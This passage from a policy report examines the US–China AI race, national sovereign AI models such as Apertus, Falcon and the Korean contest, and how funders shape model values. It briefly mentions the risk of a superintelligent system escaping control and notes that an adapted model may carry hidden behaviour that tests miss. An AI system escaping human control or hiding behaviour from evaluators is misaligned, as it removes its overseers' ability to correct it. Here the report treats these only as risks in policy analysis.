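Other RAND papers propose safer approaches to the same period. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains little by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance. Both proposals conflict with MAIM, in which peace depends on projects staying vulnerable.

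### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race in order to argue against it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

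- Its rivals have not grasped what superintelligence means. But then they are not racing, and there is nobody to beat.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because the data centres, power demand and movements of researchers would give it away.
- Its rivals think they can win. The race is then very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Rivals can keep pace with the project if their spies can get into it. Security that keeps the spies out makes an attack more attractive, and putting everything in one place gives an attacker a single target.

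If the same assumptions hold, an accident is more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement, which leaves researchers little time to work out how to control each new system, and competition gives them a reason to skip that work. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but argue that it is more likely if the assumptions behind racing are true. The third danger they describe is that the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country.

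The paper concludes that the race between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Each state can hold back or race. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and higher numbers are better. They follow the paper's text rather than its printed table, which, read in the usual order, would make holding back the best choice in every case.

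| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

In this game, racing is the better choice only if the rival races, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would be better whatever the rival did. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back earns 10p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

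The low threshold comes from illustrative payoffs. A government that was confident of winning safely would replace the 2 with something above 10, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also has a much less encouraging example. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it. If the risks of war and of tyranny at home raised the total risk of racing to 40%, 60% confidence would be enough. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that winning is itself dangerous, and those who trust their engineers and their own good intentions may not believe it.

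It also matters whether states can check on each other. Arms control tends to fail when inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence, because satellites can see very large data centres and such a project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. They borrow this test from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, but Vaynman and Volpe argue in the RAND collection that AI's civilian and military uses are so similar and entangled that inspections would have to be very intrusive. Today's frontier developers sell general-purpose models to the public and train their successors on the same kind of chips, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view. Katzke and Futerman admit that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

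### Is China racing?

In a trust dilemma a state should race only if it expects its rival to, so China's actions matter a great deal. The Chinese government does spend public money on AI. In October 2026 Wei Wei, a department head at the industry ministry, said that the national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) had invested in a first group of projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The entire fund is worth about as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest in five days. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) noted that Wei did not say which companies had received money or how much. At least one deal is public. The fund joined a 1.4 billion yuan investment in Kling AI, a video-generation business, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).

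The fund is only part of the total. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how the state came to dominate technology investment. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, estimated in early 2025 that Chinese governments probably spent more on AI than American federal and state governments, but that American private investment was vastly larger than Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares the approach to how Beijing built its solar and electric-car industries, by putting state capital into new companies. A Manhattan Project, by contrast, would concentrate the money in one place.

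Private companies do most of China's frontier AI work. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*), about four fifths of the size of the national fund. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the investment, kept control of the company and repeatedly told investors of plans to pursue AGI. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* found in China's official registry of AI models that state-owned firms had registered a handful each, with seven from the computer maker Inspur and five from China Telecom, mostly for infrastructure and applications. It concluded that companies drive development and are pursuing different specialities without a common plan.

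The Chinese state can still influence AI companies. The legal study *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines its three roles as their investor, customer and regulator. Johnson (2025) goes further and argues that Beijing is mobilising state bodies, elite labs and companies together. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites local AGI programmes that began in 2020 and a national plan from August 2025 with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

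*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) takes the opposite view, calling the race story powerful but misleading. It found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, and described the government as mainly interested in spreading AI through the economy. The Wire China has since warned against reading too much into that. In 2026, Chinese companies released two state-of-the-art models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which surprised people who thought Chinese labs weren't interested in the frontier.

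The two accounts differ mostly over how much weight to give official plans. Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state helps fund the industry and encourages its ambitions. There is no public evidence that China runs a single centralised AGI project. A secret one is possible, though hiding it would be as hard for Beijing as for Washington. An American programme meant to beat a Chinese Manhattan Project might well lead China to start one.

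### What merging the American labs would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. Pooling the companies' chips should speed up American work and lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead could reduce racing, since it would leave room for the safety pause Aschenbrenner hopes for. But a single project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas, and China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

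As an invented example of how these effects combine, suppose the best American company would reach AGI in 24 months and the best Chinese company in 30. A merger makes the Americans a fifth faster, which cuts 24 months to 20, but the reorganisation adds two months. They finish in month 22, and their lead grows from six months to eight.

China can cancel this gain by working only 7% faster, which would let it finish two months sooner. If it also merges its labs, and likewise loses two months but works a fifth faster, it finishes in month 27. The American lead is then five months, shorter than before either country merged its labs, because the same percentage increase in speed saves more months for the country with further to go.

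Theft changes the sums again. Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and with more effort. A project that was large enough could even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Suppose that a theft would cut the lead to one month, and that spies have an even chance of success against the companies as they are now:

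| Situation | US finishes | China finishes | Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Average lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate companies | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 50% | 3.5 months |
| Separate companies, better security | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 25% | 4.75 months |
| Merged, China does not react | Month 22 | Month 30 | 8 months | 25% | 6.25 months |
| Merged, China merges and spies harder | Month 22 | Month 27 | 5 months | 50% | 3 months |

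A merger gives the best result if China does nothing and the worst if it reacts strongly. In this example, improving the companies' security without a merger achieves almost half of the possible gain. Hadshar and Davidson note that the government could provide that security or require it by law.

Their best guess is that China would react, so centralising would probably intensify the race without making an American victory much more likely. They hold this view tentatively, and think it is a mistake to be very confident that centralising would be good.

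### The case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a fast race could be safer than a slow one. In her view, states stumble into wars mainly because they misjudge each other, and the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI. AGI simulations might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if both sides used similar simulations, they would be less likely to surprise each other.

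Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and the amount of compute in use. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and warns against developing it as a secret weapon. Her argument gives little support to a classified national project, which would speed up the work while hiding it from the governments it most alarms. It better supports an open programme, or leaving development to companies that publish a lot about their models.

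Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies already cut corners to stay ahead. Some used to hold models back for months before release, but outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks, and the three leading American developers all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also expected much faster progress than Kreps, who puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. He forecast that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and progress in 2026 has been much closer to his forecast. The uncertain period that worries Kreps may therefore be short even without a state programme, and governments have little time left to arrange the openness her argument depends on.

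## Why would a country that cannot lead pay for its own models?

Only the United States and China have companies at or close to the frontier. South Korea, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates have nevertheless paid for national models, and advisers are urging Britain and the European Union to do the same.

Governments usually call the aim sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can keep using and controlling if foreign suppliers withdraw. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, defines it more broadly as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. Almost any spending on AI would fit that definition, so it helps to ask what a national model is for. Advocates expect it to protect the country if foreign supply is cut off, give it bargaining power, build skills and industry, or serve languages and sectors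 that the market neglects.

The Centre for Future Generations expects its proposed European institute to bring faster growth, better defences against cyberattack, a reason for researchers to stay in Europe and more "strategic autonomy". It asks for €35 billion over three years, or nearly €12 billion a year. That annual sum is more than twice what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but only about as much as Anthropic now spends on computing every four months.

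### Insurance against being cut off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Legal commentators cited in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) called the order the first use of export controls against a live AI service.

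British firms had already started building on Fable 5. Andy Hazell, of the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, called the shutdown "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event" (Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*). In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, also argued that the country should not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (reported in Stan (2026), *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

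The June order showed that the danger is real, but a British model would have helped little. The shutdown lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models and those of its American competitors stayed available. A firm that lost Fable 5 could switch to the next-best American model, which was almost certainly better than anything a British programme could have trained. A national model would only be needed in a more drastic case, such as if Washington blocked all American models for months. A supplier could also go bankrupt, and Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski point out in the Surrey paper that some of the leading labs depend on huge amounts of outside investment.

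Even in the drastic case, a country could fall back on open-weight models that it had already downloaded. The insurance value of a national model is therefore only what it adds to that fallback:

value per year = chance of a cut-off × loss without any substitute × extra share of the loss that the national model prevents

As an invented example, suppose a long cut-off has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the country £20 billion. A downloaded model running on chips in the country would prevent 50% of the loss, and a national model would prevent 60%. The chips and the downloaded model are then worth £500 million a year (0.05 × £20 billion × 0.5). Training a national model as well adds £100 million a year (0.05 × £20 billion × 0.1). Most of the protection comes from having the chips and people who can run a model on them. If the country had no downloaded model it could use, the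 national model would be worth £600 million a year.

The insurance argument depends on how good the fallback is. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*, from informationmatters, describes an unplanned test in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, was dealing with a break-in and could not get help from the American models, so it turned to an open-weight model from China. Many governments would not want to trust a Chinese model with their power grid, and they may not be free to use one anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington has reportedly considered restricting American use of Chinese open models. If allies had to follow, Washington would control both their main supply and their fallback.

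Still, nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a danger, because the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be harmful. For a country that fears being cut off, it is an advantage, though its copy will slowly fall behind newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare national AI models to satellite navigation. Europe paid for Galileo because the United States could switch off GPS for its allies, though it never did. Russia revived its own system and China built one. But Galileo does the same job as GPS and will keep doing it for as long as its satellites last, whereas a model two years behind the frontier is a poor substitute on tasks that need the best one. Woodward and Rogoyski think that a "made in the UK" frontier model is impossible. They would rather run foreign frontier models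 on machines in Britain, with access guaranteed by treaty instead of commercial contract. They also think that a pound spent on basic cybersecurity currently protects critical infrastructure better than one spent on training an advanced model.

South Korea is insuring a single function, cybersecurity. Fears of losing access to foreign models sped up its plan for a cybersecurity model of its own, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), and in September the government chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build it (*Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, The Korea Herald, 2026). Covering one function is a sensible way to limit the cost, since a state can work out which services must never stop. But a second-best model may not be good enough for cyber defence, because attackers will use the strongest model they can get.

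### Bargaining power

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, says sovereignty means having enough leverage to make one's own choices, which does not require owning every layer of the technology. A country has leverage over a supplier if it can manage without that supplier or has something the supplier needs.

A second-rate model does little to help a country manage without American AI. A national model must be clearly better than the free ones to be worth much as insurance or to make a negotiator's threat to switch to it convincing. Most countries with bargaining power get it from other parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Korea's memory factories probably give it more influence in Washington than a national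 model will.

Britain has nothing comparable, and the think tank IPPR doubts that the country could control such a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform. Its paper *Locked in* (2026) recommends working with other middle powers to manage the dependence on American models. It also reports that Washington asked labs to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The institute's work is useful to the American companies, but that did not guarantee it access to their models.

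*Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government's science advisers warned Britain could become a "high-value AI customer". Such customers do have some power over companies that must recover hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But in June, Anthropic's government did not let it keep serving its foreign customers, even though the company wanted to.

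### Skills and industry

People who train a large model learn things that users of a finished one don't, such as how to clean trillions of words of text, how to keep thousands of chips working together and what to do when a training run goes wrong. They can then adapt foreign models, judge what suppliers tell them and advise their own government.

There is some evidence that funding a national model builds domestic talent. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, Nam (2026) reports that a Korean industry official who criticised the design of the national model contest still credited it with expanding the country's pool of talent. Teven Le Scao, first author of the paper on BLOOM, a publicly supported model trained in France, went on to work at Mistral, now the country's best-known AI company. But skilled people can also leave. Abu Dhabi paid for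 the Falcon models, and several of the engineers who led the training soon founded Adaptive ML, which has offices in Paris and New York.

If the aim is to build skills, the model doesn't have to outperform others. Several modest training runs, with the methods and mistakes published, would teach more people than one big run. The industrial aim is harder to meet, because customers have to prefer the national product. Public support can even hurt the companies it was meant to help. Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, has admitted that the contest left the losers with a stigma.

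### Languages and sectors that the market neglects

Developers design tokenizers, the systems that split text into pieces for a model to process, mainly around English. Tokenizers split text in many other languages into several times as many pieces, so the same sentence costs more to process and uses more of the limited amount of text the model can handle at once. The model was also trained on less text in those languages, so it makes more mistakes. No company has much reason to fix this for Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak. In its developers' tests, the Swiss public model Apertus translated German into Romansh better than a Meta model of the same size.

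This is the clearest market failure of the four, but a new model is only one way to correct it. The main obstacle is usually a shortage of text. Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic and did not train a model of its own. Ukraine is turning court documents, teaching materials and wartime archives into public data sets, and it chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as the basis of its national language model, as its government explained in a Tony Blair Institute publication on open source. But sharing data with foreign companies to solve a language problem makes a country more dependent on them, because the better their models handle its language, the less demand there will be for a domestic one.

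The case for neglected sectors is similar. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that industry often needs a model chosen for cost, speed, security and specialisation rather than size. That is a good reason to pay for specialised models, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has to train them from scratch.

### What public money has produced

A common rule of thumb is that a training run's compute equals 6 × the number of weights (also called parameters) × the number of tokens. This allows a rough comparison of public models with one another and with the frontier.

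BLOOM was the first large attempt. More than 1,000 researchers, brought together by Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, using computer time worth about €3 million. It had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 languages and 13 programming languages. It was as large as OpenAI's GPT-3, took slightly more compute and came out two years later, yet it did worse. In a comparison by Stanford researchers, BLOOM got about 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, while GPT-3 got 42%. This was partly because BLOOM's training text was spread over so many languages, and partly because it got only two tokens of text per parameter. The timing was unlucky, as DeepMind researchers showed that a model should get about 20 just weeks after BLOOM's training began.

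Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in September 2023, followed the new rule almost exactly. It scored about 70% on the same exam, level with the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4, released six months earlier, scored 86%.

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus language model in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Its developers used text in more than 1,800 languages, left out websites that had opted out of AI training, published the data and code, and trained it partly on a charter of Swiss values. Training took about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour. On six general tests, it did as well as a Meta model of the same size from the year before. It was further behind the leading companies'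 models in mathematics and programming because it had no training in long step-by-step reasoning, which was standard at those companies by then.

South Korea's first-round models came out around the start of 2026. LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token, a now-common design that saves a great deal of compute.

| Model | Public support | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Compute (operations) | Result | For comparison |
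| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Computer time worth about €3 million | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | About 30% on MMLU | GPT-3, two years older: 42% |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | About 7 million chip-hours | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | About 70% on MMLU | GPT-4, six months older: 86% |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | About 6 million chip-hours | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 67.5% average on six tests | Llama 3.1 70B, 13 months older: 67.3% |
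| K-EXAONE, 2025–26 | Several hundred Nvidia B200 chips | 236 billion (23 billion active) | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 31 on the Artificial Analysis index (second version, August 2026) | Best model in the Korean contest: 47 |

The tests differ, so the scores can only be compared within a row. The compute figures are more informative. Compute for the public models grew about tenfold from BLOOM to Falcon and has hardly changed since, while compute at the frontier has grown a great deal. Apertus used about a third of the compute of GPT-4, a model two and a half years older, and a fortieth of the chip-hours that xAI used for Grok 4 in the same year. The public teams did respectable work with the compute they had, but none of them came close to the frontier at the time of release.

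### The Korean contest

South Korea has made the most determined attempt. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models. The government chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages.

The government made its first cut in January 2026, dropping Naver Cloud and NC AI, the games company's offshoot. Naver is Korea's largest internet company, and its model failed partly because it reused an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government then changed its rules to let in another team, the start-up Motif Technologies. In August it cut Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

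Motif's model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Its score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). But the index was worth only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to four points. Another 60 points came from experts and users, who marked Motif down for usability. Motif asked to see the detailed scores and to know whether users had tested the models without seeing the brand names.

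The ministry had announced the scoring weights in advance and agreed them with the teams, so Motif knew how entries would be judged. The result still shows that the contest was pursuing two different aims, approaching the frontier and getting Korean AI into offices and hospitals. For the first aim, the ministry should have kept the most capable model in the contest. Favouring usability over capability was right for the second, but that aim did not need a 95% target.

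The state's contribution was also small. A ministry official put the cost of the third round's chips, about 1,000 Nvidia B200s per team for six months, at 40 billion won (about $30 million) a team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). Running continuously, each team's chips would provide 4.4 million chip-hours. Even if one B200 does the work of two and a half H100s, that is less than a twentieth of the computing Grok 4 took.

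By October the government had conceded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed in April, had made the original goal out of date. Ryu asked the competing companies what it would take to work at that level, and they told him that Korea would have to pool its resources. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes the resulting second programme, which has 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money that companies must match. The state would buy shares so that taxpayers get part of any profit. The original contest continues, with a new emphasis on models for particular industries, and should produce two winners in February 2027.

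*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both programmes can last. He said companies and public bodies would use the new programme's model if it was better. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticised the claim that circumstances had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

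The government's new target is modest. It wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can already download for free. For its $3.5 billion, Korea would gain independence from China and many experienced engineers, but no ability that it lacks today.

### Adapting somebody else's model

The cheaper alternative is to start from a foreign open-weight model. A team downloads the weights, trains the model further on text in its own language or field, then on examples of good answers, and tests the result. By the rule of thumb above, training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, 1/150 of what Apertus took.

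In May 2025 the Indian company Sarvam released an adaptation of a Mistral model and reported average gains of about 20% over the original on tests in Indian languages. Critics complained that a government-backed company should build its own models, and in early 2026 Sarvam released models trained from scratch on subsidised chips. Abu Dhabi also moved from adapting a model to training its own. K2 Think, a reasoning model that its state AI university announced in September 2025, was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The next version, four months later, used a base model that the university had trained itself.

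The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends that Britain adapt open models. A national laboratory would fine-tune them for fields such as health and science, and build tests, safety layers and adapters (small sets of extra weights) that government departments could share. This would leave more money for data that only Britain has, such as its health records.

Running costs also favour this approach. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures are for using models, and the cost of training a frontier model has been rising. A government that needs a fixed standard of service, such as a model good enough to summarise medical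 notes, can soon run a fallback for very little, but one that wants to keep up with the frontier won't see the same savings. A national model that is cheap to use when it comes out will also look expensive a year later unless its developers keep improving it.

A team that adapts an existing model inherits whatever the original developer put into the weights, including mistakes and possibly hidden behaviour that tests don't find. It usually can't inspect the training data. The developer may also stop publishing new models or change the licence. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a compromise in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. Public bodies would prefer European open-weight models where independence matters, as in cybersecurity and public services, but could still buy closed models that are much better.

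### A medium-sized British model

The Alan Turing Institute's sovereignty roadmap of November 2026 proposes that Britain build a medium-sized open-weight model and give up on matching the United States and China. The Swiss and Korean results suggest that this is feasible. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,400 chips of the type used to train Apertus, so it could repeat that model's 6 million chip-hours of training in about 46 days if everyone else stopped using it. The preparatory experiments would take longer than the training run. Tens of millions of pounds might cover one such model, but keeping it up to date would be a permanent expense.

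The benefit to Britain is less obvious. A model like this would be a year or more behind, and Britain can already download Apertus, with its data and code, and build on it. Every developer serves English best. The remaining benefits are skills and the assurance of knowing exactly what went into a model, which could matter a lot to a ministry or a hospital. Private money may meet part of the demand anyway. Cosine, a London company supported by the government's sovereign AI fund, is training a coding model for banks and defence firms.

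Open weights also create a free-rider problem. Once a friendly country publishes a good, fully documented model, every other country can use it, and each new national model adds less than the one before. But if every country waits for another to do it, the only open models will be the ones American and Chinese companies choose to release. This is a better argument for dividing up the work than for building a dozen similar models.

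### Chips from abroad

All the models in the table ran on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made in Taiwan. Abu Dhabi rented the ones it used for Falcon 180B from Amazon. Korea has set aside 3.9 of the 4.7 trillion won in its new frontier programme for 10,000 of Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, so the sum presumably also covers buildings, power and other equipment, but most of the money for sovereign AI will still go on hardware that Korea cannot make.

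Relying on imported chips leaves a country less exposed than relying on an imported service. Washington can cut off a service in an evening, but chips already installed in Korea would keep working for years after the last delivery. The country would lose access to the next generation of chips, spare parts and software updates. If the frontier's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, then after three years without new chips the country's cluster would be 1/64 of its original size relative to the leaders'. The country could still run the models it had, and probably better ones that others released, but it would soon be unable to train competitive models of its own.

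Friendly countries have also had a warning about this. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. Eighteen close partners, including South Korea and Britain, were exempt. Switzerland was not, although Apertus was being developed there at the time. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

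Making chips at home is harder than making models. In *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, says Britain is unlikely ever to catch up with the leaders in the whole field, and recommends concentrating on the types of AI chip where it could have an advantage. Korea has more to build on. Upstage, one of the three remaining teams, works with FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips, and the judges counted this in its favour. A chip that runs finished models is easier to design than one that can train them, so domestic hardware will probably help with insurance long before it helps with building anything new.

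A country also needs far more chips to serve its people than to train a medium-sized model. Korea plans to offer all its citizens free AI services by the end of 2026, and the state is giving the three groups that will run them 512 B200 chips to start with, according to *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). That is about one chip for every 100,000 people. The companies have chips of their own and the government has promised more support, but if foreign services became unavailable tomorrow, a shortage of chips would limit Korea well before a shortage of models did.

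## Can public funding determine the values an AI system expresses?

Some advocates want a public model because they believe that whoever pays for development can make AI reflect democratic, European or national values, and that wide use will then spread those values. For this to work, the funder must control the choices that shape the model, those choices must change what the model tells people, and enough people must use it.

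An AI system's values can mean those expressed in its answers, such as whether it describes an exiled dissident as brave or as a criminal. They can also mean those reflected in how people govern, release and use it, including who sets its rules, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether the police may use it to watch protesters. Either can be democratic without the other, since a company controlled by one founder could still sell a chatbot that praises democracy. The Centre for Future Generations relies mainly on governance. Member countries would keep ultimate control of its proposed institute, and expert boards would check the work against the institute's mission.

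A funder can control a programme's governance more easily than the AI system's answers, because it can write its conditions into a grant agreement or a founding treaty. Its control over the answers is less direct and varies across stages of development.

### Where values enter a model

The first stage is the choice of training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how developers tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of a European language model. They filtered Russian text by topic because Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, and unfiltered web text on those subjects would mostly express the official view.

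A funder can insist on filters like these, but nobody can read trillions of words to check the result. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training set for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those searched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the material in. Strict filtering would also remove a good part of the available text in some small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

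A funder has the most direct control over a model's answers during later training. Developers write guidelines, have people or another model score answers against them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The funder can write the guidelines, choose the judges or both, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

Once the model is finished, whoever runs it can add a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) and filters that block certain questions or answers. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that when users ask Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, certain questions, the service ends the conversation and erases it. A funder controls the system prompt and filters only if it runs the service itself or sets terms for the companies that do.

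The funder of a closed model can also keep control over who uses it and for what, though large customers may resist, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance. A funder that publishes the weights gives up most of that control.

### The Swiss charter

Apertus, the Swiss public model, shows how this works in practice. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a charter of 11 articles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. They used it to train the model on controversial subjects, in six steps:

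1. They separated controversial prompts from ordinary ones.
2. For each controversial prompt, they collected answers from other models playing various characters, one of them based on the charter, and ten answers from Apertus itself.
3. They gave the full charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 9. The score was an average weighted by Qwen's confidence in each number. If Qwen gave a 20% probability to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the answer scored 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1.
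4. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs, to rank them more accurately.
5. The researchers turned each result into a percentile, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that did no better. An answer that matched or beat eight of the ten got 0.8.
6. They adjusted the weights to make answers with high percentiles more likely, while keeping the model close to its earlier version.

The researchers also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral replies, an average of 97.3% agreed. Most of the articles would suit a chatbot in any country, which makes this agreement less impressive. They require accurate answers, courtesy, refusal of harmful requests and honesty about being an AI. The most recognisably Swiss article, on collective decisions, favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and gradual change.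 Only 61% said that chatbots should definitely follow it, compared with 91% for the article on preventing harm, and respondents ranked it among the less important. The survey covered only Swiss residents, so it cannot show whether people in other countries would have approved of the charter as much.

Public money paid for Apertus, but researchers wrote its charter and used Qwen, a Chinese company's model, to judge what the charter required in each case. If Qwen has a slant on the status of Taiwan, for example, the training could pass it on to Apertus, since the charter does not mention Taiwan. The researchers tested Qwen's judging by having it make good answers progressively worse and checking that the scores fell. This shows whether Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but it would not reveal a political slant.

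Hernández-Cano and colleagues also recommend a system prompt that summarises the charter and reminds the model to write German the Swiss way, without the letter ß. Anyone who runs the model can delete this prompt. A Swiss funder that wanted more control could pay for Swiss judges, at least for a sample of the hardest questions, but it could not make foreign users keep the resulting values.

### Do models take after their creators?

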